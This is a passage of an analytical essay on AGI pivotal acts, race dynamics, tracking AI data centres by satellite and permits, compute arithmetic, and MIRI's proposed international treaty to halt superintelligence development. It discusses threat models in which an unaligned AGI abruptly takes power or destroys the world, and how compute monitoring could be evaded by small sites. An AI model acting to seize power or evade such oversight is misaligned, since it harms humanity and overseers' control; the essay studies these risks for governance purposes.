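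Yudkowsky had conceded part of Critch's case the year before. In a preface to the 2021 discussion, he noted Critch's reminder that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't try it. He thought some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather cooperate than destroy the world, and said his pessimism was about what would happen once the technology had spread further.

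### Whether smaller measures could add up

A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* argued that the concept leads people to look for heroic solutions. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to another. A team of heroic firefighters might prevent a particular disaster, but most of the plant's safety comes from those layers. In Yudkowsky's card game, thirty cards that each add one percentage point would raise the chance of a red ace from 50% to 80%, though none of them is pivotal.

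Another commenter replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future without major deliberate action. General rules about complex systems are of little use in a situation with no precedent. The disagreement is partly about whether the safeguards would fail independently. If each of ten safeguards independently stops 20% of catastrophes, together they prevent almost 90%. If they all work on responsible developers and fail on the same reckless one, adding more achieves very little.

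In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano agreed that AI might take power from humanity abruptly, but called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He favored smaller measures, none of which would have to be decisive by itself. He argued that aligned AIs could reduce the danger by helping with safety research, demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AIs might do, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

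Christiano also found it strange to seek overwhelming power to carry out a limited policy such as restricting powerful computers. A laboratory with that much power could dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Yudkowsky preferred this route even though he thought that building the necessary AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Christiano agreed that achieving the same policy politically would be an unusual success, but he gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave to humanity surviving by any means. The objection is strong because it relies on Yudkowsky's own estimate of the technical danger. To answer it, Yudkowsky would have to be extremely confident that governments won't act, and Christiano doubted that Yudkowsky knew enough about government for that.

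### Hidden safety problems

All this assumes that the first project could tell whether its AGI was safe. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* adds to Dai's old complaint about closed teams. It argues that some safety problems may be "illegible", meaning hard to recognise or to explain to others, and that a small team was unlikely to discover all of these in time. Even if alignment was easy, the team could never be confident enough to justify switching its AI on. A cautious team would therefore never do so, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that went ahead anyway would be reckless.

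Small chances of missing a problem add up quickly. In a hypothetical case with ten hidden problems, a team with a 90% chance of finding each has only a 35% chance of finding them all. If enough outside reviewers join to raise the 90% to 99%, that 35% rises to about 90%.

Byrnes replied that any other project would probably have the same faults, and that a bad plan may still be better than the alternatives. This is a fair answer to the charge that the plan was pointless. A team that is only 35% sure that its AI is safe could sensibly use it if the only alternative was a rival's AI with a 5% chance of being safe. But rival teams may reason the same way, and each will probably trust its own work too much. The argument could then persuade several teams to go ahead when none of them should.

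### When the leaders are large and watched

The plan allowed for an expensive first project. MIRI wrote that AGI might come from anything between a small start-up and a large multinational collaboration. In the same year Yudkowsky named DeepMind, which Google already owned, as the obvious candidate for a sufficient lead in resources. The cost of AGI mattered mainly because it determined how soon others would follow. An expensive first AGI gives the world more time, but how much depends on how fast the price falls. If the first AGI costs $10 billion and the price halves every year, an organisation with $10 million has to wait about ten years, or three if the price falls tenfold every year.

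Secrecy matters because nobody can police rivals they can't find. If dangerous training needs a conspicuous data centre, a government can send inspectors or cut off the electricity without a superhuman AI. This undermines the part of the case against weak pivotal acts that assumed the chips were everywhere. The other part still holds, because those who control the data centres may not want to stop and a government may not want to make them. Disabling AI chips, the act used as an illustration, would also work only if AGI needed many specialised chips. If a personal computer and the right idea were enough, the act would have to affect almost every computer in the world.

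A lead of a few months gives the leading project a chance to perform a pivotal act only if AI ability jumps suddenly, as Bostrom's comparison of leads and takeoffs showed. Gradual progress would also make a pivotal act less urgent, since the first AGI would probably not be able to destroy the world alone. Both points apply however much AGI costs.

A large company under close observation would find it especially hard to act alone. Its many employees might object or leak the plan, and its own government could take control of it, as Bostrom expected. Foreign states might also try to deter or sabotage it before it was ready. Yudkowsky's six requirements are still useful for assessing such a company, particularly for asking who can give it orders and whether a foreign government could steal its models. But its size makes several of them harder to meet. Thousands of employees are harder to screen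 than a small team, and a board that answers to investors is unlikely to give one technical leader almost unlimited authority.

States acting together could still do what the plan assigned to one project. Byrnes still counts pivotal acts among the few available options, and another participant in the discussion of Dai's post said that MIRI was still working on one, an international ban on AI. States would not need an AGI to carry out a ban, but a ban that only delayed AGI for a few years would not meet the original definition of a pivotal act. It would have to last long enough for people to learn how to make AGI safe, or to become wise enough to decide what to do with it.

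## 2020–2026: Training sites become visible

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act rested partly on the idea that AI chips were everywhere, so nobody could stop dangerous projects by watching a few places. Chips have spread, but the leading developers have also packed more and more of them together. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used just two gaming graphics chips to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew much of the field to deep learning. OpenAI probably used 25,000 much faster chips to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The chips at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, now have the combined peak speed of about a million NVIDIA H100s.

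Developers built on this scale because they could expect a better model if they spent more. In 2020, a team at OpenAI had found that language models improve predictably with more compute, more data and larger networks. The compute used to train frontier models has since grown about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. In mid-2024, the leading data centres had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2, Elon Musk's site in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.1 million.

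### What makes a campus conspicuous

A cabinet of 72 recent NVIDIA chips is a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. That power turns into heat, which is too concentrated to remove by blowing air out of the sides of the building. Epoch AI explains that a liquid carries the heat from the chips to water, which releases it outdoors through cooling towers or chillers with rows of fans. This equipment has to stand outside, where satellites can photograph it.

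The power supply is also hard to hide. At full size, Abilene needs about 1.2 gigawatts, somewhat more than Seattle uses on average. It has a 200-megawatt substation, a 1-gigawatt substation and its own gas plant. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centres, used permits and satellite images to estimate the gas plant's initial capacity at 360 megawatts and its construction time at 13 months.

Gas turbines and diesel backup generators pollute the air, so American developers normally need a permit for them. The application is often public and may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Sometimes it reveals a site's size well before the site is running. In November 2026, Texas approved 620 gas engines with a total capacity of 2,582 megawatts for another OpenAI campus, still under construction in Shackelford County (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's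 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). An earlier permit for the same campus covered only 709 megawatts, less than half of what it needs, so an estimate based on that permit alone would have been far too low.

About 3,000 people from several organisations were working at Abilene in July 2025, which makes leaks hard to prevent. The cost is also hard to conceal. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power used by computing equipment, not cooling or lighting), with about $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to buildings, land and utilities. Abilene has 824 megawatts of IT power, so it cost about $31 billion. Companies that spend this much have to tell investors how the work is going.

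In 2008, Yudkowsky expected that an AI project would need nothing as conspicuous as a uranium enrichment plant. The leading projects now need facilities that conspicuous. The Manhattan Project showed that outsiders can fail to notice even large sites, but its managers did not have to file public permits for their generators, and nobody could buy satellite photographs of their factories. A government that wanted a secret AI campus today could withhold the permits and swear the builders to secrecy, but hiding the cooling equipment from other countries' satellites would be much harder.

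### From a photograph to an estimate

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a public database of 13 large American sites. A year later the database covered 96 sites, mostly in the United States, with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch AI finds sites and estimates their computing capacity.

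They usually start with a lead from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an existing database. The lead may give only a rough location. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched free satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

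Next, the researchers look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: outdoor cooling, a row of backup generators and a substation. Free satellite images are taken often enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the researchers buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They also use permits, company statements and sometimes video or thermal images from drones.

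They then estimate the site's power from its cooling:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. The researchers estimate each unit's capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow that converts to about 212 megawatts.

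The last step is to work out how many chips that power can run. If the researchers don't know which chips a site has, they infer the type from what its owner has recently bought. For Abilene they had better information, because Crusoe, the company that built the campus, had disclosed that each of the eight buildings would hold 50,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the calculation is:

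8 buildings × 50,000 chips × 2.5 = about 1 million H100-equivalents

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that most frontier training runs use, so the whole campus can perform about 2 × 10^21.

Where possible, the researchers compare several sources. They had six for the total power of each Abilene building, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. The timeline in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, depends on different evidence at each stage:

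| Date | Buildings counted as running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Satellite image and a Crusoe announcement |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Building filing and satellite images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Finished exteriors and the time building 1 had taken |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Statement by an Oracle executive to investors |
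| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | The time building 3 had taken |

Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The million-chip figure includes two buildings, a quarter of the total, that Epoch assumes are running. Epoch bases this assumption on an earlier building, which took about seven months to go from the same stage to operation.

The same kind of assumption had already caused an error in mid-April 2026, when Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operational because the third and fourth looked finished from above. On 22 April, Oracle posted that only 200 megawatts were running, and Epoch AI went back to counting two buildings, according to its *Changelog*. It now estimates that the third and fourth began operating in late May, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported that they were still not online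 in June. Such errors of weeks or a few months matter little for tracking the industry's growth, but they could matter a lot to a rival trying to judge a short lead.

### What the map leaves out

Epoch estimates that about 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when researchers misidentify equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power.

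Satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that even very large data centres may look too generic to identify without a lead. Images also reveal little once construction ends, because the chips are indoors and a full car park shows only that staff are probably at work. The study's author had worked on Epoch's database, so the two aren't fully independent.

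The study does show that images can expose false or premature claims. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, Musk's AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site, but photographs from a commissioned flight in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

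In November 2025, Epoch's database covered about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, prioritizes the largest ones and has only begun to expand beyond the United States. A government with its own satellites and the power to demand sales records could probably find much more. But Epoch warns that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together may hold a significant amount of compute.

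### From a site to a training run

A site's speed puts a rough limit on the training runs it can carry out. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a run gets only part of their peak speed. If Abilene ran at 30% of its peak for 100 days, the total would be:

2 × 10^21 FLOP per second × 0.30 × 100 days × 86,400 seconds per day = about 5 × 10^27 FLOP

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) assumed 40% rather than 30% for a similar calculation, which would raise the total to about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. At 30%, but with only the six buildings that Oracle has said it delivered, the total would be about 4 × 10^27. Berg and Ho put GPT-4's training run at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 3 at about 4 × 10^26. At 30%, the full Abilene site could therefore support a run about 250 times as large as GPT-4's and 13 times as large as Grok 3's.

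This is what the campus could do if OpenAI devoted all of it to one model. The company also needs chips to run experiments and serve users, and it might spread a large run over several sites. Satellite images do not show that a run of this size has happened.

By the same arithmetic, a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and chips as efficient as Abilene's could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is more than Grok 3 took, and Epoch could miss a site that small. A frontier run may need even less computation. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP. Abilene could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. A run of that size spread over 100 days would need only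 about 2% of the campus, or 16 megawatts.

backslashN's Shortform (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. The figure also covers only the runs that produced finished models, and a company has to pay for many experiments to learn how to do such a run efficiently. An unknown group with 16 megawatts would have to steal or rediscover that knowledge. Still, the size of the largest campuses reflects a company's whole business more than the minimum compute needed for one strong model, and that minimum may keep falling.

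### Who uses the chips and for what

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show who was using it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from other companies, and Epoch notes that the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. Outsiders may also be wrong about what a building is for. In April 2026, Epoch removed six structures from its count for a Meta campus in Ohio after an industry expert explained that they did not hold the AI chips researchers had assigned to them. The campus's projected capacity fell from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1 million.

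A site's user can change without any visible building work. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take the entire capacity of Colossus 1, the Memphis site with the disputed turbines. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that this came to more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 NVIDIA chips, and that SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, was renting them to a direct competitor. Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* reports that Anthropic uses the older site to run finished models for its customers. The public learned from the companies that one of the world's best-documented AI sites had quickly changed both its user and its purpose.

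Outsiders know even less about the models themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders can't see what is happening inside AI companies. It proposes that the companies regularly report how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. Such reports would provide some of the missing information, but readers would have to trust the companies or whoever checks their figures.

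Letting outsiders in doesn't necessarily inform the public either. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. MIRI had given a similar reason for keeping its research private, though it had no large computers. The expense of developing AI has not removed this reason for secrecy, and it has given companies a commercial reason as well.

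In late 2026, the public learned slightly more about how capable the unreleased models are. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said that laboratories rarely share such data. The charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to 凤凰网, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so it is an incomplete guide to what a model can do.

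Unless they have spies or informants, competitors know about as much as the public. Their situation falls between the race model's private-information and public-information cases, because they know roughly how many chips their rivals have but much less about the rivals' methods and unreleased models. If differences in method matter more than differences in hardware, a rival's data centres are a poor guide to how far ahead it is.

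### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive American government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The agency disclosed that frontier AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, but it named neither the companies nor the systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) compiles the first reactions. British officials confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery and said it posed no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing but couldn't yet share all the details.

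Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the discoverers in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had been there all along, and they don't affect the post-quantum standards that the US government has adopted. The companies said they had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

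However, both companies have changed their plans and are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. American and British authorities had been aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

The companies were among the most closely watched in the world during those months. Anyone could look up estimates of the power, cost and chip count of their largest sites, but those estimates gave no sign that the companies' models had found flaws in widely used cryptography, because a chip working on a mathematical problem looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

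The discovery was secret from the public, but not from the US government. The companies' account suggests that officials learned of it from the companies, not by monitoring the models. Bostrom had expected intelligence agencies to follow the most promising projects closely, and they may do so, but this case provides no evidence of it. The companies had good reasons to tell the government, since they depend on the same cryptography as everyone else and other people needed time to replace it. A developer that hoped to use its discovery against rivals would have had a reason to keep it secret.

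Others can still find a result that a company keeps private. Two companies found these weaknesses separately, much as academics had rediscovered Britain's secret work on public-key cryptography. The joint statement warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. A single company's secret might therefore last only months, though that could be enough for a project with a short lead.

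The case concerns one dangerous ability, and neither company claimed to have built AGI. A system that could do most human work might be harder to hide, because more employees would use it and its effects would be more varied. Inspectors or checks built into the chips might help measure how much training a site was doing. But to learn that a finished model could break a code, inspectors would have to test it or see the results of someone else's tests.

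## 2022–2026: From pessimism about regulation to proposals for a halt

Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) also counted against relying on regulation. Because chips were everywhere and algorithms were improving, he argued, restraint by the strongest developers would only delay the moment when a weaker one could build a dangerous AGI. He also doubted that the strongest would hold back, because the leaders of some large laboratories, including Facebook's, openly scorned talk of AGI safety.

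This argument applies even if the first AGI is expensive and public, as long as the cost keeps falling until somebody careless can pay it. In 2022 Yudkowsky mentioned a complete worldwide halt only in passing, as the one exception, but nine months later he called for something close to it.

### The call to shut down large training runs

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in a TIME magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and set a ceiling on the compute anyone could use for training. They would lower the ceiling as algorithms became more efficient.

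In 2008, he was unwilling to rely on limits on supercomputers, because AI had no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium and laptops would eventually catch up. The new plan treated the GPU as that ingredient, and its falling ceiling addressed the problem of laptops catching up. But he took hope from friends' reports that people outside the AI industry, on first hearing about the risk of extinction, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI. He didn't give the size or scarcity of GPU clusters as a reason for hope.

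A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum tried the article on four friends who didn't work on AI. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but still favoured a drastic slowdown because experts took the danger seriously. Another supported safeguards but thought the article overwrought. Though the sample was very small, these reactions resemble the ones that had encouraged Yudkowsky.

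### Why MIRI changed its strategy

During 2023, MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands. MIRI (2024) stated this aim more bluntly in its *2024 Communications Strategy*, saying it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

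Bourgon explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Such an agreement would be very hard to reach and enforce, so until recently MIRI had put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop dangerous AGI from spreading. It changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its efforts to reach the public had gone better than expected. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI researcher, had begun to warn the public. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone how likely AI was to lead to a doomsday. MIRI gave the same two reasons, more briefly, in its April 2024 newsletter.

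Bourgon didn't mention that frontier training now needed large, conspicuous data centres, and the timing also suggests that this didn't cause the shift. Chips were no scarcer in March 2023 than they had been nine months earlier, when Yudkowsky said they were everywhere. Despair about technical work doesn't explain the timing by itself either, since MIRI had given up on its main research programme in 2020 and spent the next two years looking for another plan. Politicians and the public, however, started listening only in 2023.

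That opening would probably not have been enough without the despair. A commenter who defended the new strategy admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they expected researchers to make AI safe in time. Another reader warned that if MIRI publicly relied on the premise that researchers would not succeed in time, and alignment research then appeared to make progress, real or not, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings.

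Large-scale computing influenced the plan more than the decision to adopt it, because it gave governments something to control. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argued that shutting down one company or banning data centres in one place would achieve little, because there is plenty of land elsewhere and other companies would buy the same chips from Nvidia, which can't make enough to meet demand. He argued that an effective law would gather the expensive chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

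GPT-4 may also have made regulation look more useful, though Bourgon counted it only as bad news. GPT-4 was evidence that AGI might need few new algorithms. In that case, AGI would be more likely to come from a very large training run than from an idea anybody might have, and governments have a better chance of stopping the training run.

MIRI's expectations remained low. Bourgon thought that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan was even less likely to. If governments weren't ready to order a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to impose one later. Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote, expecting more from technical research that could persuade scientific advisers and the heads of AI laboratories than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, no government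 has agreed to a halt, while the heads of several laboratories have called for a slowdown. This fits her expectation, though it doesn't show that research persuaded them.

### What the proposed agreement would limit

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Two months later, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version at a conference in 2026. An earlier draft that Andrea Miotti helped to write, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, had a limit on compute as its main provision.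 MIRI's team combined limits on training with control over chips and research.

The table gives the team's proposed limits on training. It also shows how long 16 H100 chips, or OpenAI's whole Abilene campus, would take to reach each limit at 30% of peak speed.

| Compute | Proposed rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring | 12 days | 17 seconds |
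| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of an existing model beyond this amount | 4 months | 3 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | No larger training run of any kind | 3.3 years | 28 minutes |

These limits are far below current practice. GPT-4's training run was about 21 times the highest limit, and those of two cheaper models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were about four and five times the limit. People could keep using models like these, but training a new one on that scale would require a special exemption. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and they thought setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. The full report calls the numbers best guesses that need further study.

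The second part of the agreement would require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into one of a small number of supervised facilities. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The rule would therefore not affect most home computers, but it would cover many organisations besides the leading AI companies.

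The table shows that someone with a cluster within the 16-chip limit could pass the monitoring threshold within two weeks without anyone noticing, but would need more than three years to reach the highest limit. Thirty such clusters working together could reach that limit in about 40 days, which helps explain why the agreement also restricts research on training a model across scattered computers.

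Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards. This is feasible because the industry depends on a few companies. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. Scher and colleagues also wanted to find the chips already in use. New chips may soon outnumber these, but the team pointed out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

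The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues thought that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short. They suggested lifting the restrictions once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems for years and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. The world would also need strong safeguards against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. The single project resembles MIRI's earlier plan, in which one careful project would come first and keep the others from building a dangerous AI. Under the halt, however, states would stop everyone before such a project started, and no company would have to seize the power to stop the others.

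### Restricting ideas as well as chips

If governments limited only hardware, AI could still improve through better algorithms. The agreement would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on anything that would make the agreement harder to verify. An international technical body would review some of this work and ban the rest. Research on medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other narrow uses could continue.

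Scher and colleagues gave three reasons for this. First, they cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the compute required by a factor of seven on its own, and another such idea could come with little warning. Third, a different approach to AI might need far less compute than deep learning. The team accepted that the agreement would have to stop research on such an approach before it succeeded, because it would fail afterward.

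This is the old worry that a small group might need only the right idea, now central to a plan built on finding large data centres. It also means that governments would have to watch researchers, as Bostrom had expected in 2014. Scher and colleagues thought this manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. That may be right for deep learning, but it is less reassuring about a new approach, because the people who discover one may not belong to that group and could run their early experiments on fewer than 16 chips.

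The restrictions also go further than MIRI's policy of nondisclosure by default, because governments could forbid other people to do such research. The team cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment somebody thought of it. But Soares had found it very hard to tell in advance whether a theoretical idea would make AI more powerful, and officials would face the same difficulty with much less knowledge of the work. They would miss some dangerous ideas if they interpreted the rule narrowly, and stop a lot of harmless research if they interpreted it broadly.

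Another weakness of the plan, which has become more important since its publication, is that it mainly limits the training of new models and lets people run existing ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this would not be enough once an AI could automate much of AI research, because it could then find more efficient algorithms. Governments would also have to control how people used finished models, which would be more intrusive. By autumn 2026, METR was examining how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. An agreement negotiated now would probably need rules on running models that the 2025 draft left out.

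### Who would have to join

Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates quantify the argument of *AGI Ruin* and imply that a halt must eventually cover every country.

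The United States and China would start the agreement and run it through a council whose decisions both must support. They would then recruit other states by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, or by imposing sanctions if necessary. States that stayed outside could not buy advanced chips. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to cooperate with steps to prevent it from building superintelligence after it left.

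A worldwide ban looks like a unanimous strategy in Yudkowsky's 2008 classification, the kind he considered hopeless because one defector can ruin it. The agreement is meant to make it a majoritarian strategy, in which the strongest states cooperate and compel the rest. The concentrated chip industry makes this more plausible than it was in 2008, because a state that can't buy or make the chips can't easily defect.

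If somebody still tried to build superintelligence, the agreement would allow members to attack the facility with cyber weapons or conventional force as a last resort. Yudkowsky had similarly written in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and accept some risk of nuclear war. A commenter objected that this went well beyond enforcing a treaty, since it would apply to countries that had never signed one. Another cited Israel's airstrikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, neither of which led to a war. Someone else replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Risking nuclear war might make sense to somebody who is almost certain that AI will otherwise kill everyone, but one reader who put the chance below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane".

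In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky replied that the threat should be so clear that nobody would need to carry it out. Wars often start because one side fails to understand what the other will do, and he mentioned a theory that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he misread Britain's polite diplomatic warnings. This is a good reason to state the threat plainly, but the threat works best against a small state that has stolen chips. If China or the United States broke the agreement, the other would be threatening a nuclear superpower. The agreement therefore depends mainly on both continuing to prefer it to a race.

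Governments may not agree to a halt, because each may well expect to gain from being first to build superintelligence, whereas neither superpower expected to gain from a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that governments were not worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but argued that this would change if leaders understood the danger. Nuclear diplomacy offers mixed evidence about what a treaty can do once a state has changed its mind. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and still went on to test a bomb, though not until 2006, 21 years later.

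The team also took seriously the objection that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. It answered that the present course is worse, because an obedient superintelligence might give permanent power to whoever built it, possibly as few as one to ten people. This answer fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the argument, since the team doesn't think developers are on course to control a superintelligence. But it may persuade people who worry more about who controls AI than about losing control of it.

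MIRI's writers disagree about how to begin. The notes to the book's draft treaty advise governments not to start with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. The governance team describes a gradual route, in which the United States and China would first start tracking chips at home and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then tell each other about major training runs before starting them, and only later negotiate limits. The gradual route is more realistic, and its early steps would be useful even without a final agreement, but chips and efficient algorithms would keep spreading in the meantime.

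### What governments have done

Several governments have included training compute thresholds in their rules, though mainly to decide which developers deserve extra scrutiny. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2025, California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

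The European Commission has been able to enforce the European rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported that month. It can evaluate the models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

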